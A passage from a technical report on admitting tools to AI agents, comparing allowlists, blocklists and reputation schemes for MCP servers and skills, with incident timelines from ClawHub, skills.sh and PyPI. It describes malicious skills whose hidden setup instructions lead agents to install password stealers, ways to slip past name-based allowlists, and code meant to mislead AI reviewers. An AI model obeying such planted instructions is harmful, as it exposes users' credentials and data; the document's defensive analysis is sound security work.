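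Other 2026 proposals deal with the reputation of whole agents, but two of their ideas also apply to tools. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets the required score by the risk of each task, so a tool could be trusted to suggest restaurants but not to handle payroll. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) replaces the single score with one for each kind of task, and lets an agent with a good record on one payment app start with some trust on a similar one. It also finds that this transfer of trust can be used to launder a reputation.

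There is little evidence yet of how well any such score would work in practice. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a public log of reputation records to work alongside MCP, but states that it measured no live system. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studies an existing system, the reputation registry of ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for agents. The registry publishes feedback but leaves the scoring to others. It stops owners from rating their own agents but places no other limit on who may rate, so forged feedback is an obvious worry.

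### Honest publishers with no history

Judging tools by their track record puts every new publisher at a disadvantage, including honest ones, which is known as the cold-start problem. Dr. Dresing & Pehl, a German software company that posted on a Microsoft forum as audiotranskription (2026), ran into it after years in business. When the company renewed its software-signing certificate, the new certificate used a new key, so the old certificate's reputation didn't carry over. Four months later, SmartScreen was still warning customers about its installers, although antivirus scans had found nothing. The company asked how a small publisher with few downloads could ever build a reputation. The connector for an obscure accounting program would have the same trouble, because the few firms that need it will never install it hundreds of times.

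One answer to the problem of new tools is probation, in which a tool runs under restrictions while it builds a record. *The Trust Fabric* (2025) describes a similar design for networks of agents, which isolates agents with low trust or limits how often they may act. Probation allows a new tool some use while reducing the risk to its first users. It works best for tools that can prove useful without sensitive access. A calendar connector, for example, can't build a record if it isn't allowed to read the calendar. ClawHub's 14-day rule is a weaker form of probation, because an account can sit idle for two weeks and reveal nothing about its owner.

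Sponsorship lets an established party lend its reputation to a newcomer. Microsoft re-signs every app in its store with its own certificate, and apps installed from there never cause a SmartScreen warning. This benefit covers only the sponsor's copy, however. In *SmartScreen false positives*, a developer complains that Windows still warns about the installer on his own website even though Microsoft distributes the same app. A sponsor also has to review what it vouches for, or its endorsement soon becomes meaningless, so for the newcomer, seeking sponsorship amounts to applying for a place on an allowlist.

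Identity checks are cheaper. They make a publisher easier to find after an attack and make it harder to come back under a new name. *SMCP* (2026), a proposed secure variant of MCP, would have a registry verify each tool's identity and supporting evidence before listing it. But a verified name doesn't show that a publisher has behaved well, and Microsoft no longer treats it as if it did. Programs signed with an "extended validation" certificate, which costs more than an ordinary one, used to get a good SmartScreen reputation by default, but now they have to earn it like any other program. Customers of Microsoft's own signing service, which costs about $10 a month and checks the publisher's identity, also start without a reputation. MCP is further behind, since public servers don't yet publish signed evidence about themselves. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) attributes this to the lack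 of a standard.

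## The case for admitting only approved tools

A company can list the outside tools its agents need, but nobody can list all the malicious ones, because attackers keep making more. A company whose agents work with mail, calendars, source code and a customer database may need a dozen tools, and with an allowlist it has to examine only those. To keep a perfect blocklist for a registry of 10,000 tools, somebody would have to examine all 10,000 and then every new arrival. Attackers can add any number of tools to the registry without getting one onto the company's allowlist.

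An allowlist also gives the company fewer chances to admit a malicious tool. Suppose, as before, that 50 of the 10,000 tools are malicious, and that 100 employees each pick three tools at random. On average, 1.5 of their 300 choices would be malicious (300 × 0.005). Real employees don't choose at random, and many would choose the same popular tools, but under open admission the risk still grows as they try new ones, while under an allowlist it grows only as the company approves more tools.

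Any rule will sometimes be wrong about a tool that nobody has examined. Supporters of allowlists would rather block a safe tool than admit a malicious one, because that mistake is easier to undo. An employee who can't load a tool can ask for it, and an administrator can approve it the same day. A malicious tool may copy the company's mail for months before anyone notices, and the company can't get those copies back.

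### Application control

Administrators of ordinary computers have long allowed only approved software to run, a practice called application control or application whitelisting. Sedgewick and colleagues consider it significantly more effective than conventional antivirus software against unknown malware, which matters because attackers increasingly tailor malware to particular targets. It also keeps out software that isn't malicious but is unlicensed or has security holes.

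The Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for the country's cyber security advice, includes application control in its Essential Eight, a baseline of measures it recommends to organisations. The baseline also includes patching, multi-factor authentication and regular backups. The American and Australian recommendations are expert advice rather than trial results, but they agree closely.

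Application control has to prevent every unapproved program from running. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, a portal where staff can install approved applications doesn't qualify, and neither does a cloud service that checks a program's reputation before it runs. The portal, for example, doesn't stop a program that arrives by email.

It also has to recognise the approved ones, and some ways of doing so are much easier to fool than others:

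| What the rule checks | Sedgewick and colleagues | Australian Signals Directorate |
|---|---|---|
| Folder path | Very weak, unless only administrators can change the folder's contents | Suitable if permissions prevent unauthorised changes |
| File name | Too general to use alone, since an attacker can reuse the name of a harmless file | Unsuitable, as are package names |
| Publisher's signature | Needs little upkeep, but admits everything from the publisher, including old versions with known flaws | Suitable if the rule combines the publisher's name with the product's |
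| Cryptographic hash | Accurate wherever the file is and whatever its name, but every update needs a new entry | Suitable |

Sedgewick and colleagues find that combining signatures and hashes is the most accurate method, but warn that it can be a significant burden to maintain. For each patch a publisher releases, the administrator checks the signature and adds the new hash. Many products can reduce this work by using a "trusted updater", a program whose changes go onto the list automatically. An attacker who controls the updater can therefore add malicious software to the list.

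Attackers can also misuse approved programs. Most allowlists approve the programs that come with Windows, and some of those can run other code. The Directorate therefore advises organisations to add Microsoft's blocklist of such programs to their allowlist. Agent tools have a similar problem because many local MCP servers start through npx, a launcher that fetches and runs packages from npm. An allowlist that approved npx alone would approve nearly everything on npm, so a useful entry must also specify the rest of the command.

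Both agencies treat application control as something that needs continuing attention. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend starting in a monitoring mode, which records what the list would have blocked without blocking it. They consider allowlists generally infeasible for home users and small offices, which have no central management, but strongly recommend them for computers at high risk. They advise organisations in between to weigh the added security against the disruption and the staff needed to maintain the list. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which users with more to lose had more reason to refuse unknown tools.

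### How Claude Code checks a server

According to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*, anyone running Claude Code can by default connect any MCP server. An administrator can change this with an allowlist, a denylist (Anthropic's word for a blocklist) or both. Claude Code then checks each server before loading it, and again whenever a user reconnects it:

1. It merges the lists. Entries can come from the organisation's settings, a project's settings or the user's own, and Claude Code combines them into one allowlist and one denylist.
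2. It checks the denylist. If any entry matches the server's address, command or name, Claude Code blocks the server, and nothing can override the match.
3. It checks the allowlist. If nobody has set one, the server loads. Otherwise the server needs a matching entry.

The merging step can defeat the purpose of the list, because an employee can add an unapproved server to the allowlist in her own settings and Claude Code will accept it. To prevent this, the administrator has to turn on a separate setting that makes Claude Code ignore every allowlist except the organisation's. Even then, an employee can block more servers for herself, because denylists always merge.

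Without an allowlist, every server that passes the denylist can load, while an empty allowlist lets only exempt servers load. Anthropic exempts servers that the organisation itself supplies, with some exceptions, and built-in ones such as the connection to the user's code editor. If the app that starts the session registers a server inside its own process, that server skips all three steps, including the denylist.

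An administrator can avoid most of this matching by deploying a file with a fixed set of servers. Users can't add to the set, and Claude Code ignores servers that come with plugins. The denylist can still remove servers from the set. This works well for a company that knows which dozen tools it needs. The ordinary allowlist is a better fit if the company wants to approve fifty tools and let each employee choose among them.

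Users aren't always told when a policy blocks a tool. If an employee tries to add an unapproved server, Claude Code tells her that enterprise policy doesn't allow it. But if she was already using the server when the policy changed, it disappears from her list without warning. Anthropic advises administrators to tell people beforehand, and offers logging that shows which servers they use. The logging can serve the same purpose as the monitoring period Sedgewick and colleagues recommend.

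### A calendar connector labelled "github"

An entry in either list can identify a server in one of three ways. A name entry matches the label the user gave the server when adding it. A command entry matches the exact command that starts a local server, including every argument in the same order. A URL entry matches the web address of a remote server and can include an asterisk to cover many addresses.

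Suppose a company has approved GitHub's MCP server but not the calendar connector published yesterday. An employee adds the connector anyway and labels it "github". Whether it loads depends on the kinds of entry in the allowlist, and on whether the connector is a local program or a remote service:

| Entries in the allowlist | Local connector labelled "github" | Remote connector labelled "github" |
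|---|---|---|
| The name "github" | Loads | Loads |
| The name "github" and the command for another approved tool | Blocked | Loads |
| The name "github" and the URL of GitHub's server | Loads | Blocked |
| A command and a URL, with or without the name | Blocked | Blocked |

Claude Code stops admitting local servers by name once the allowlist contains any command entry, and remote servers once it contains any URL entry. A list with only one of these entry types can therefore still admit the other kind of server by name. If an administrator starts with a name and later adds GitHub's URL, a local program can still get in under the old name, though she might think she has tightened the whole list. Deleting the name entry would prevent this.

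Anthropic warns that a name entry is "not a security control" because the user chooses the label, which carries no information about the program behind it. The warning also applies to denylists, because a user can get around a blocked name by renaming the server. Name entries still help people who want to follow the rules avoid loading the wrong server by accident.

Command and URL entries are stronger, but neither identifies the code itself. As with any path rule, an entry for a command that runs a script at a certain path offers little protection if the user can edit the script. An entry that names a package without a version approves whatever npx fetches under that name. Claude Code also ignores environment variables when it compares commands, and Anthropic points out that some of these variables change what a program loads at startup. A URL entry approves an address, but the operator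 can change the software behind it. Every allowlist that doesn't pin an exact version has the problem of whether an old approval should still count after such a change.

URL patterns are also easy to get slightly wrong. In Claude Code, the pattern `https://staging.example.com/*` covers only the standard HTTPS port, so it doesn't match a server at the same address on port 8443. In an allowlist, this mistake blocks a good server and somebody complains, whereas in a denylist it lets a bad server through and perhaps nobody notices. A pattern that is too broad has the opposite effect and can let a bad server through an allowlist, but administrators can reduce this risk by writing narrow entries and adding more when people ask.

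### Copilot's managed settings

GitHub added similar lists to Copilot, its coding assistant, in August 2026. Administrators can identify servers by URL, command or name, but GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) likewise describes the name as a convenience and not a security control. Copilot's lists fail closed, so a malformed or unverifiable configuration blocks servers.

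Copilot combines allowlists differently from Claude Code. Suppose the company's settings approve servers A and B, and a second source of settings approves B and C. Claude Code would accept all three unless the administrator has locked the list. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* explains that a server needs approval from every source that defines an allowlist, so Copilot would accept only B. A denylist match in any source blocks a server. Adding a source can therefore only make Copilot's rules stricter, which is a safer default for a company whose administrators may forget to lock the list.

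Copilot also puts web addresses into a standard form before comparing them, so an attacker can't disguise a blocked address by replacing a letter with its code, such as writing "%65vil" for "evil". But administrators can't block GitHub's own built-in servers. In cloud sessions, the lists also don't cover servers defined in a repository's custom agent profiles, and GitHub suggests using a firewall to block those servers.

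In GitHub's older method, a company runs its own registry and sets Copilot to "registry only". Copilot then accepts a server if its name or identifier appears in the registry, so the method works like the name-only list in the table above, but with a better catalogue. Users can get around it by editing a configuration file. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* calls the matching less secure and recommends the managed settings instead. The registry method is still in public preview, and GitHub is not prioritizing its development.

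Amp, another coding agent, also uses a registry as its allowlist. Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist* explains that approval of a local server applies to the package's name and type, not to a specific version. Unlike the Hermes plugin, Amp fails closed, blocking every server if the machine that would start one can't reach the registry. A registry failure can therefore stop legitimate work, even with tools the company approved long ago.

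A list also works only in software that enforces it. Besides Copilot, Visual Studio Code can run Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* warns that the Claude and Codex integrations can't enforce Copilot's managed settings, so Visual Studio Code disables both agents by default wherever those settings apply. Administrators can allow them again, but the agents then run without Copilot's controls on MCP servers.

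### Docker's rules for registering and using a server

Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, also offers a gateway that passes requests between agents and MCP servers and can refuse them. Administrators write its rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. Under Docker's *MCP access policies*, the gateway refuses any request the policy governs unless a rule permits it. If one rule permits a request and another forbids it, the gateway refuses it.

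The gateway applies these rules when a developer registers a server and again when an agent tries to use it. To approve a calendar server, an administrator can permit registration only if the server has both the name "calendar" and the expected address. Requiring both stops a developer from registering a different server under the approved name, or the approved server under a different name. The second case matters because the rules for use identify servers by name, so a ban on "calendar" wouldn't affect the same server registered as "diary".

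She then needs separate rules for how agents use the tools. She might permit only functions labelled read-only, so that an agent could look up appointments but not change them, though such labels are only hints. Docker can also ask for confirmation before a call, but it warns that an agent running on its own may answer the prompt automatically. It recommends prohibiting operations that must never happen.

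Withdrawing approval takes the same care. A new rule against registration doesn't affect servers that developers have already registered, so the administrator must also forbid the use of each registered name. The gateway's strict default applies only to users for whom the policy is active. The gateway permits all MCP activity for everyone else, including any team the administrator leaves out of the policy by mistake.

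Docker's rules can also produce a blocklist, if an administrator starts with one rule that permits everything and then adds prohibitions.

### A company's list and a public catalogue

A company that puts a tool on its private allowlist has judged that it needs the tool and that the tool is safe enough for its data. The operator of a public catalogue can't judge what a particular company needs, and can judge safety only for users in general. A connector that reads every message in a mailbox might be acceptable to a small shop but not to a hospital.

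A catalogue is also not an allowlist unless the agent refuses every tool outside it. Anthropic's Connectors Directory lists MCP servers for its Claude apps, but Anthropic says anyone with the address of an unlisted server can add it as a custom connector. By the Australian standard, the directory is a portal, not application control. Visual Studio Code treats a company's registry and its managed allowlist separately. According to Microsoft, since version 1.145 it blocks a server that is in the registry but not on the allowlist, and lets a server on the allowlist run even if the registry doesn't list it.

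Companies can still use catalogues to find candidates. Microsoft's *Define MCP Server and Tool Approval Policy* describes how a company might decide which ones to accept. It recommends classifying servers by the data they read, the actions they take and the outside systems they call, since reading calendar entries is very different from sending mail in somebody's name. The company should name the reviewers, the evidence they need and how often they will repeat the review. It should assess the vendors of third-party servers and review the code and design of servers it builds itself. Each approval should also apply to only one agent, so that a tool approved for the accounts team doesn't become available to every agent in the company.

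Microsoft treats servers from its own catalogue as a separate category because it has already tested them for accuracy, speed and reliability. A server could have all of these qualities and still leak data, so a company that relies on somebody else's approval needs to know what the approval covered.

### What catalogue reviews cover

Anthropic labels each connector in its directory either "Community" or "Verified". When a developer submits a connector, Anthropic scans it automatically and by default lists it as Community. Anthropic may then choose connectors that look highly useful and give them a slower review, in which people test whether each function works. Those that pass become Verified. Developers can't apply for this review, so a connector without the Verified label hasn't necessarily failed it.

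Every listed connector has to meet the same criteria. Its descriptions must match what it does. They may not contain hidden instructions, tell Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere or make it call tools the user didn't ask for. A single function may not mix reading with writing, which makes it easier to ask for confirmation before changes. Anthropic also forbids connectors from taking data out of Claude's memory or chat history, and excludes some uses, including moving money. The calendar connector whose description told the model to fetch the user's last ten emails would break several of these rules, but the scan or a reviewer would have to detect the problem.

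Anthropic labels a connector Verified after testing its tools for quality and compatibility and finding that the connector meets its policy at the time. Anthropic states that this isn't a security audit or a guarantee of performance, and that the developer can change the tools afterwards. Community and Verified connectors have the same access to a user's data once the user grants it. Anthropic's policy mentions ongoing reviews, but in its terms for developers Anthropic accepts no obligation to monitor listed software, though it may test any listing and remove it for any reason. Users benefit from any checks Anthropic makes, but they can't assume that a particular check has happened.

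OpenAI also must review and approve plugins before developers can publish them in the ChatGPT Directory. Its rules used to address apps, but its *Plugin guidelines* now cover every plugin in the directory, including those that contain only skills. The rules for MCP servers apply to plugins that include one. For apps, OpenAI has asked developers to supply connection details for their MCP server and guidelines for testing it. Applying the same process to skills closes a gap, since a malicious instruction can do harm without a server.

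Docker goes further for the local servers in its catalogue, because it builds them itself. Each entry names one exact revision of the publisher's source code, identified by a hash, so a reviewer's findings still apply to the code the entry names (Docker, 2025). Every night, an automated process looks for newer revisions and opens a request to update the entry. Two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, read the changes and report any risks. A critical finding blocks the update, while less serious ones produce a warning or let it pass.

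The code under review might contain instructions meant to mislead the reviewing agents. Docker therefore runs the agents in isolated containers, where they can read the code but not change it, have no direct internet access and hold no passwords. This limits what a misled agent can do, though the agent could still write a favourable report. When Docker described the system in December 2025, people made the final decisions, but the company planned to approve most updates automatically once it had tuned the checks. By then the reviews had found real security flaws but nothing malicious, so it was not yet clear whether they would catch a deliberate attack.

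Docker's catalogue also marks each server as coming from a known publisher or from the community. The mark shows who is responsible for the server, and Docker reviews the code in both cases. Remote servers are harder to check because their providers can change the code without sending Docker anything to review, whereas Docker builds and signs every local server in the catalogue.

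## Whether bad tools can be listed before they do harm

A blocklist protects only people who try to install a malicious tool after its entry takes effect. Anyone who installed it earlier has already given it access. If installations arrive at a steady rate, then

victims ≈ installations per hour × hours until users' software enforces the entry.

Suppose 50 users an hour install a fake calendar connector that steals data. It will have about 1,200 victims if users' software starts refusing it after 24 hours, or 50 if that takes one hour. The delay includes the time somebody takes to notice the theft, the time the list's maintainers need to confirm it, and the time before each user's software fetches the new entry. Fetching the list once a day adds 12 hours on average, so the connector would have about 600 victims even if the maintainers listed it the moment it appeared.

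The attacker can then publish the connector again under a new name. If every name attracts 50 new installations an hour, ten names used in succession would bring in 12,000 victims if each lasted 24 hours, or 500 if each lasted an hour. Ten copies published on the same day would bring in fewer because they would partly compete for the same users.

Agents that install tools without asking could raise the rate of installation. Koi (2026), a security company, published its audit of ClawHub in the voice of an OpenClaw bot that regularly fetches new skills. If such agents raised the rate to 500 installations an hour, ten names lasting an hour each would have 5,000 victims, about four times as many as the original connector reached in a day. But an agent can also look up every tool just before installing it, which few people would bother to do. This removes the wait for a daily update, but somebody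 still has to discover the malware first.

The speed of blocking also affects whether an attacker returns under a new identity. Let *r* be the installations per hour, *T* the delay in hours before the list blocks the tool, *v* the attacker's average earnings per victim, and *c* the cost of a new identity, including the work of preparing a new listing. Blocking deters the attacker only if *c* is greater than *vrT*, the amount an identity earns before it is blocked. At 50 installations an hour and a dollar per victim, an identity earns $1,200 if the list takes 24 hours to block it and $50 if the list takes one hour. An attacker who pays $100 for each identity will keep returning in the first case and give up in the second. A registry can therefore deter attackers either by blocking tools faster or by making new identities more expensive.

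According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing on ClawHub in early 2026 required only a text file and an account more than a week old, so a publisher spent nothing but preparation time on each attempt. ClawHub now requires accounts to be 14 days old, but an attacker can register many accounts on the same day and use them one at a time. The rule then delays the first attack but adds almost no work or expense to later ones.

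Rotation doesn't increase all of an attacker's other costs. Koi found ClawHub skills that installed Atomic Stealer, a program that copies passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Macs. Criminals can get it for $500 to $1,000 a month. At $1,000 a month, an attacker has to make $2 from each victim to cover the fee if there are 500 victims, or about eight cents from each if there are 12,000.

### Malware that changes with each copy

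Antivirus companies have dealt with the same problem for decades. Their oldest method is the signature, a hash or a distinctive run of bytes that identifies a known piece of malware. A signature works well on a virus that copies itself exactly. Malware authors responded by writing programs that encrypt or rearrange themselves differently in every copy, so an exact signature for one copy doesn't match the next. The fake antivirus program that Google's engineers tracked in 2012 changed about every ten minutes. A list of exact hashes with a one-hour delay would have been about six versions behind.

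Antivirus vendors kept signatures, which are precise and take little computing power, but added methods that don't need an exact match. Looser signatures describe features shared by a whole family of malware. Emulators run a suspicious file in a simulated computer, where it may decrypt itself and expose a known part. Behaviour monitors detect actions such as the mass copying of saved passwords. Vendors also moved lookups to their own servers, so that they could act on a new sample without waiting for customers to update, and built reputation systems such as Symantec's Polonium for files that no analyst had seen.

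The malware that ClawHub skills delivered in early 2026 shows why vendors still need these broader methods. *ClawHavoc* (2026), an analysis of the attack by the Chinese security company Antiy, reports that 26 of 65 antivirus engines recognised one Atomic Stealer sample. Much of the program's data was encrypted. When Antiy's analysts decrypted the settings of several samples, they found the same web address and identifying text in all of them. The samples differed mainly in which types of file they stole. A rule that looks for the shared text could match every sample if the scanner could decrypt it, whereas a list of hashes would need an entry for each.

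### Websites that last ten minutes

Google Safe Browsing, a blocklist of dangerous websites and files, protects more than 5 billion devices, according to Google's *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*. In its standard mode, Chrome used to check websites against a copy of the list stored on the user's device and updated every 30 to 60 minutes. But by March 2024, Google had found that most unsafe sites existed for less than ten minutes (Google, 2024).

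Such a list would have missed most visits even with perfect detection. Suppose Google had listed a site the moment it appeared, the site lasted ten minutes, and people visited it at a steady rate. The average visitor would have had a one in twelve chance of receiving the new entry in time with hourly updates, or one in six with half-hourly updates.

Google therefore made Chrome check sites in real time by default, against a list on Google's servers. Such checks could reveal every site a person visits, so Chrome sends only an encrypted fragment of the site address's hash, through a server run by another company, Fastly. Fastly can see the user's IP address but can't read the fragment, which it passes to Google without the IP address. A similar arrangement could let agents check tools without telling the list's operator which tools each user has. If real-time checks repeatedly fail, Chrome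 temporarily goes back to the list on the device. This is safer than allowing every site without a check and less disruptive than blocking them all.

Real-time checks remove only the last part of the delay. Google says they protect users from sites it has already confirmed to be unsafe. For newer sites, users can turn on Enhanced protection, which shares more data with Google and uses machine learning to judge sites that nobody has confirmed to be unsafe. Google had earlier added a predictive system for unfamiliar downloads because of the same limit.

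### ClawHavoc

ClawHavoc was the first big test of how quickly a skill registry could remove malware. Antiy CERT dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 more. Of these, 354 came from hightower6eu, the account to which VirusTotal traced 314 skills. Koi disclosed the campaign the next day, and by 3 February the OpenClaw community reported that it had removed the known skills by hand. If the removals were complete, most of the skills published on 31 January were available for one to three days.

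Counts of the campaign differ. Koi examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. By 16 February it had found 824 in a registry of more than 10,700. The malicious skills' share of the registry fell from 12% to under 8%, but their number more than doubled in about two weeks. Antiy CERT counted 1,184 packages from 12 accounts by 5 February, including packages that ClawHub had already removed. It attributes 677 to hightower6eu, nearly twice as many as the account uploaded on 31 January, perhaps because Antiy counted several versions of the same skill.

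The removals were incomplete. Antiy CERT lists base-agent and bybit-agent as skills that appeared on 28 and 29 January. Koi publicly listed both as malicious, but researchers at Snyk could still install them four days later, on 5 February, so the delay was in acting on the warning. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, found that eight of the 76 malicious skills they had confirmed were still available that day.

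The attackers also came back quickly. On 2 February, a Snyk researcher found a malicious skill named "clawhub" with 7,743 downloads. The skill, published by an account called zaycv, posed as the official tool for managing skills. According to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, it disappeared from the marketplace on 3 February, but later that day another Snyk researcher found a renamed copy with nearly 100 installations. Two more skills from zaycv were still available on 5 February, so removing a single skill had evidently left its publisher free to continue. By then, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had linked more than 40 skills with the same pattern to one attacker.

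OpenClaw's founder then added a way for users to report skills, and the registry began to hide any skill that three different users had reported. This removes skills faster because nobody has to confirm the reports first, but it also lets three accounts hide an honest competitor's skill, at least temporarily. PolySwarm, a malware-analysis company, describes how attackers adapted by moving their instructions from skills into user comments on ClawHub, where a blocklist of skills has no effect.

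### An old template with a new server

After the February disclosures, ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal and its own ClawScan. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for malicious skills that these checks had missed between February and May 2026 and found five that users could still download. These five cases don't give a failure rate, but they show what each kind of entry would have caught.

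Two of the skills targeted people who use TradingView, a service for following financial markets. Both instructed the agent to complete a fake setup step that installed a password stealer. More than 300 skills in the original campaign used the same method, and only the server and the stealer were new. ClawHub's automated audit passed one skill and gave no verdict on the other. A list of known server addresses would also have missed both, but a rule that detects the setup instructions could have caught them.

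For another skill, omnicogg, the attacker kept using the original campaign's server, which was still delivering malware more than three months after the campaign was disclosed. The harmful command was encoded at the start of a file, followed by 22 megabytes of padding that made the file too large for many scanners to process. A blocklist entry for the server's address could have caught the skill, but only if the scanner had read the start of the file and decoded the command. Another security company, JFrog, disclosed omnicogg in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

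The remaining two skills exploited agents for profit without installing known malware. One sent people with financial questions to links that earned its publisher a commission, and the other had agents pool cryptocurrency in a scheme that favoured its operator. Neither would match a list of malicious files. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

ClawHub's record is better over a longer period. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 627 malicious skills in a 20 April snapshot of 66,157. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 remained in the registry, and ClawHub had labelled all 23 malicious or suspicious. The snapshot also suggests that the early removals took longer than people thought. It dates from more than two months after the ClawHavoc campaign became public, yet 552 of the malicious skills came from hightower6eu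 and another ClawHavoc account. Some of these may have come from an older archive, which a record of when each skill disappeared from the registry would confirm or rule out.

### The same attacker on PyPI and skills.sh

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* offers the clearest comparison, because it follows an attacker who used two kinds of registry in July 2026. The attacker, a GitHub user called karli-paperclip, imitated two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use.

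The attacker uploaded a malicious Python package to PyPI on 13 July. Defenders spotted it in less than two hours, and Amazon's scanner and a researcher, Kamil Mańkowski, reported it. Mańkowski found a second package, uploaded on 20 July, in less than an hour.

Meanwhile, the attacker's skills were among the most popular on skills.sh, a public registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel. They had appeared on 5 July as exact copies of Paperclip's real skills. On 11 July the attacker added setup instructions that made agents download and run a program for stealing passwords and keys. Zenity noticed the skills late on 1 August, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report. By then they had been malicious for 22 days, which at the same installation rate would produce 264 times as many victims as two hours.

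By August, skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installations for the whole group of skills, but Zenity Labs does not know how many people the attack affected. The total combines installations of several skills that refer to one another, can count the same user many times, and includes some installations from before 11 July.

Part of the difference is probably that several companies continuously scan PyPI for malicious code. The skills were mostly text. Their main files described ordinary tasks, and the harmful command was in a secondary document that an agent would open only when it had to install Paperclip. Any check made when the skills first appeared would have found nothing, because they were still harmless.

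Better sharing between registries could have shortened the delay. The package that defenders caught on 13 July sent stolen data to the same domain that the skills downloaded their malware from. Searching skills.sh for that domain could have exposed the skills 19 days before Zenity reported them. On 30 July, the attacker changed one of the malware's download addresses but kept the domain, so a blocklist entry for the domain would have kept matching after an entry for the exact address stopped.

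The attackers might also have been able to get new names easily. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that Zenity's wider research found hundreds of empty package names that somebody had reserved, apparently for later attacks.

### Hours on npm and PyPI

When a popular package is compromised, an hour's delay in blocking it can allow tens of thousands more downloads. In early 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of litellm and telnyx on PyPI. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report about litellm arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the package at 2 hours and 32 minutes. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, or about 47,000 times an hour. At that rate, a 24-hour delay would have meant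 more than a million downloads. The quarantine of telnyx took 3 hours and 42 minutes, even though PyPI's software applied it automatically once enough trusted researchers had reported the package.

These times are typical of attacks on well-known packages. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 incidents on npm and PyPI in which attackers published with stolen credentials. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time stayed up for more than two and a half days. Datadog Security Labs reports that defenders discovered malicious versions of axios, a very popular npm package, about three hours after their release.

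| Malicious release | Registry | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx | PyPI | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| 41 releases from stolen accounts | npm and PyPI | Median 3.1 hours |
| base-agent | ClawHub | At least 8 days |
| Paperclip skills | skills.sh | 22 days |
| omnicogg | ClawHub | At least 6 weeks after disclosure |

The skills in the table are some of the worst cases, so their delays aren't typical of skill registries. The npm and PyPI figures are biased the other way, towards short delays, because many people watch popular packages and notice when something breaks. A little-known package can survive much longer. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one that stole Amazon cloud passwords from PyPI users between March 2021 and November 2024 and reached 37,100 downloads. It did less damage per hour than a compromised popular package would, but the damage accumulated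 over more than three and a half years.

In 2025, PyPI handled 66% of more than 2,000 malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, and the longest took four days, according to PyPI (2025). These figures exclude the time before a report. In the LiteLLM case, more than half of the exposure came before the first report, and the password stealer that lasted until 2024 went unreported for years.

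A malicious package may also have a short lifetime because its publisher withdrew it, not because defenders were quick. Xygeni's *Risky Business* describes an npm publisher who withdrew malicious packages before anyone else removed them. The first four stayed up for eight and a half hours on average and the last four for 33 minutes. Xygeni could examine the attack only because the publisher left a ninth package online. An attacker who withdraws packages this quickly reaches fewer victims, but anyone trying to analyse and list the packages is less likely to have a copy.

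### Waiting before installing

Users can make a slow list more useful by waiting before they install new releases. If their software blocks any release less than *W* hours old, they are exposed only for the part of the delay beyond *W*. The estimate becomes *r*(*T* − *W*), or zero when *W* is at least as long as *T*. Santos-Grueiro calculates that a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, and a seven-day wait 40. pnpm, a program for installing npm packages, now waits one day by default, but it installs a newer release if no older one meets the version requirement.

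Waiting to install a new release leaves users exposed for longer if that release fixes a security hole. PyPI suggests a delay of about three days but notes that update services such as Dependabot skip the wait for security fixes. Waiting also works only if somebody examines new releases in the meantime. In the LiteLLM attack, concerned users sent PyPI 13 reports. If everyone had waited, some of those reports might have come later, though scanners can find malware before it harms anyone.

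A week's wait would not have been enough for the Paperclip skills. A wait that began when they were first listed on 5 July would have ended on 12 July, the day after they became malicious. If the software had restarted the wait when the instructions changed, it would have ended on 18 July, 15 days before the skills disappeared.

### Blocking accounts and patterns

Bianco's ranking, which puts file hashes near the bottom, fits ClawHavoc well. Many of the names on Koi's list are a popular term followed by five random characters, so a program probably generated them. Blocking each of those names would not have stopped anything the program produced later under a new name.

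Blocking accounts would have worked much better. Hightower6eu and one other account published 1,067 of the 1,184 packages that Antiy CERT counted, or 90%. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that two accounts were responsible for 88% of the malicious skills in their snapshot. Blocking zaycv as soon as Snyk found its first skill would also have stopped the renamed copy. But the attackers may have used so few accounts only because ClawHub was removing skills one by one. If ClawHub blocked accounts consistently, attackers could spread the same skills over hundreds of accounts, each of which would look like an honest newcomer until its first attack. The effectiveness of blocking would then depend heavily on how difficult or expensive it was to create an account.

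Malicious tools can also come from an innocent person's account. PolySwarm notes that attackers may not have originally controlled some of the ClawHavoc accounts. In another campaign, attackers began publishing fake "improved" versions of popular coding skills in July 2026. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the original account was gone by late November, but 487 public code repositories still carried the malware. These included 413 copies made by GitHub users and 20 real projects that the attacker had altered with a stolen access key. Blocking the original account would not have covered any of these, and blocking the owners of the 20 projects would have penalized victims of the attack.

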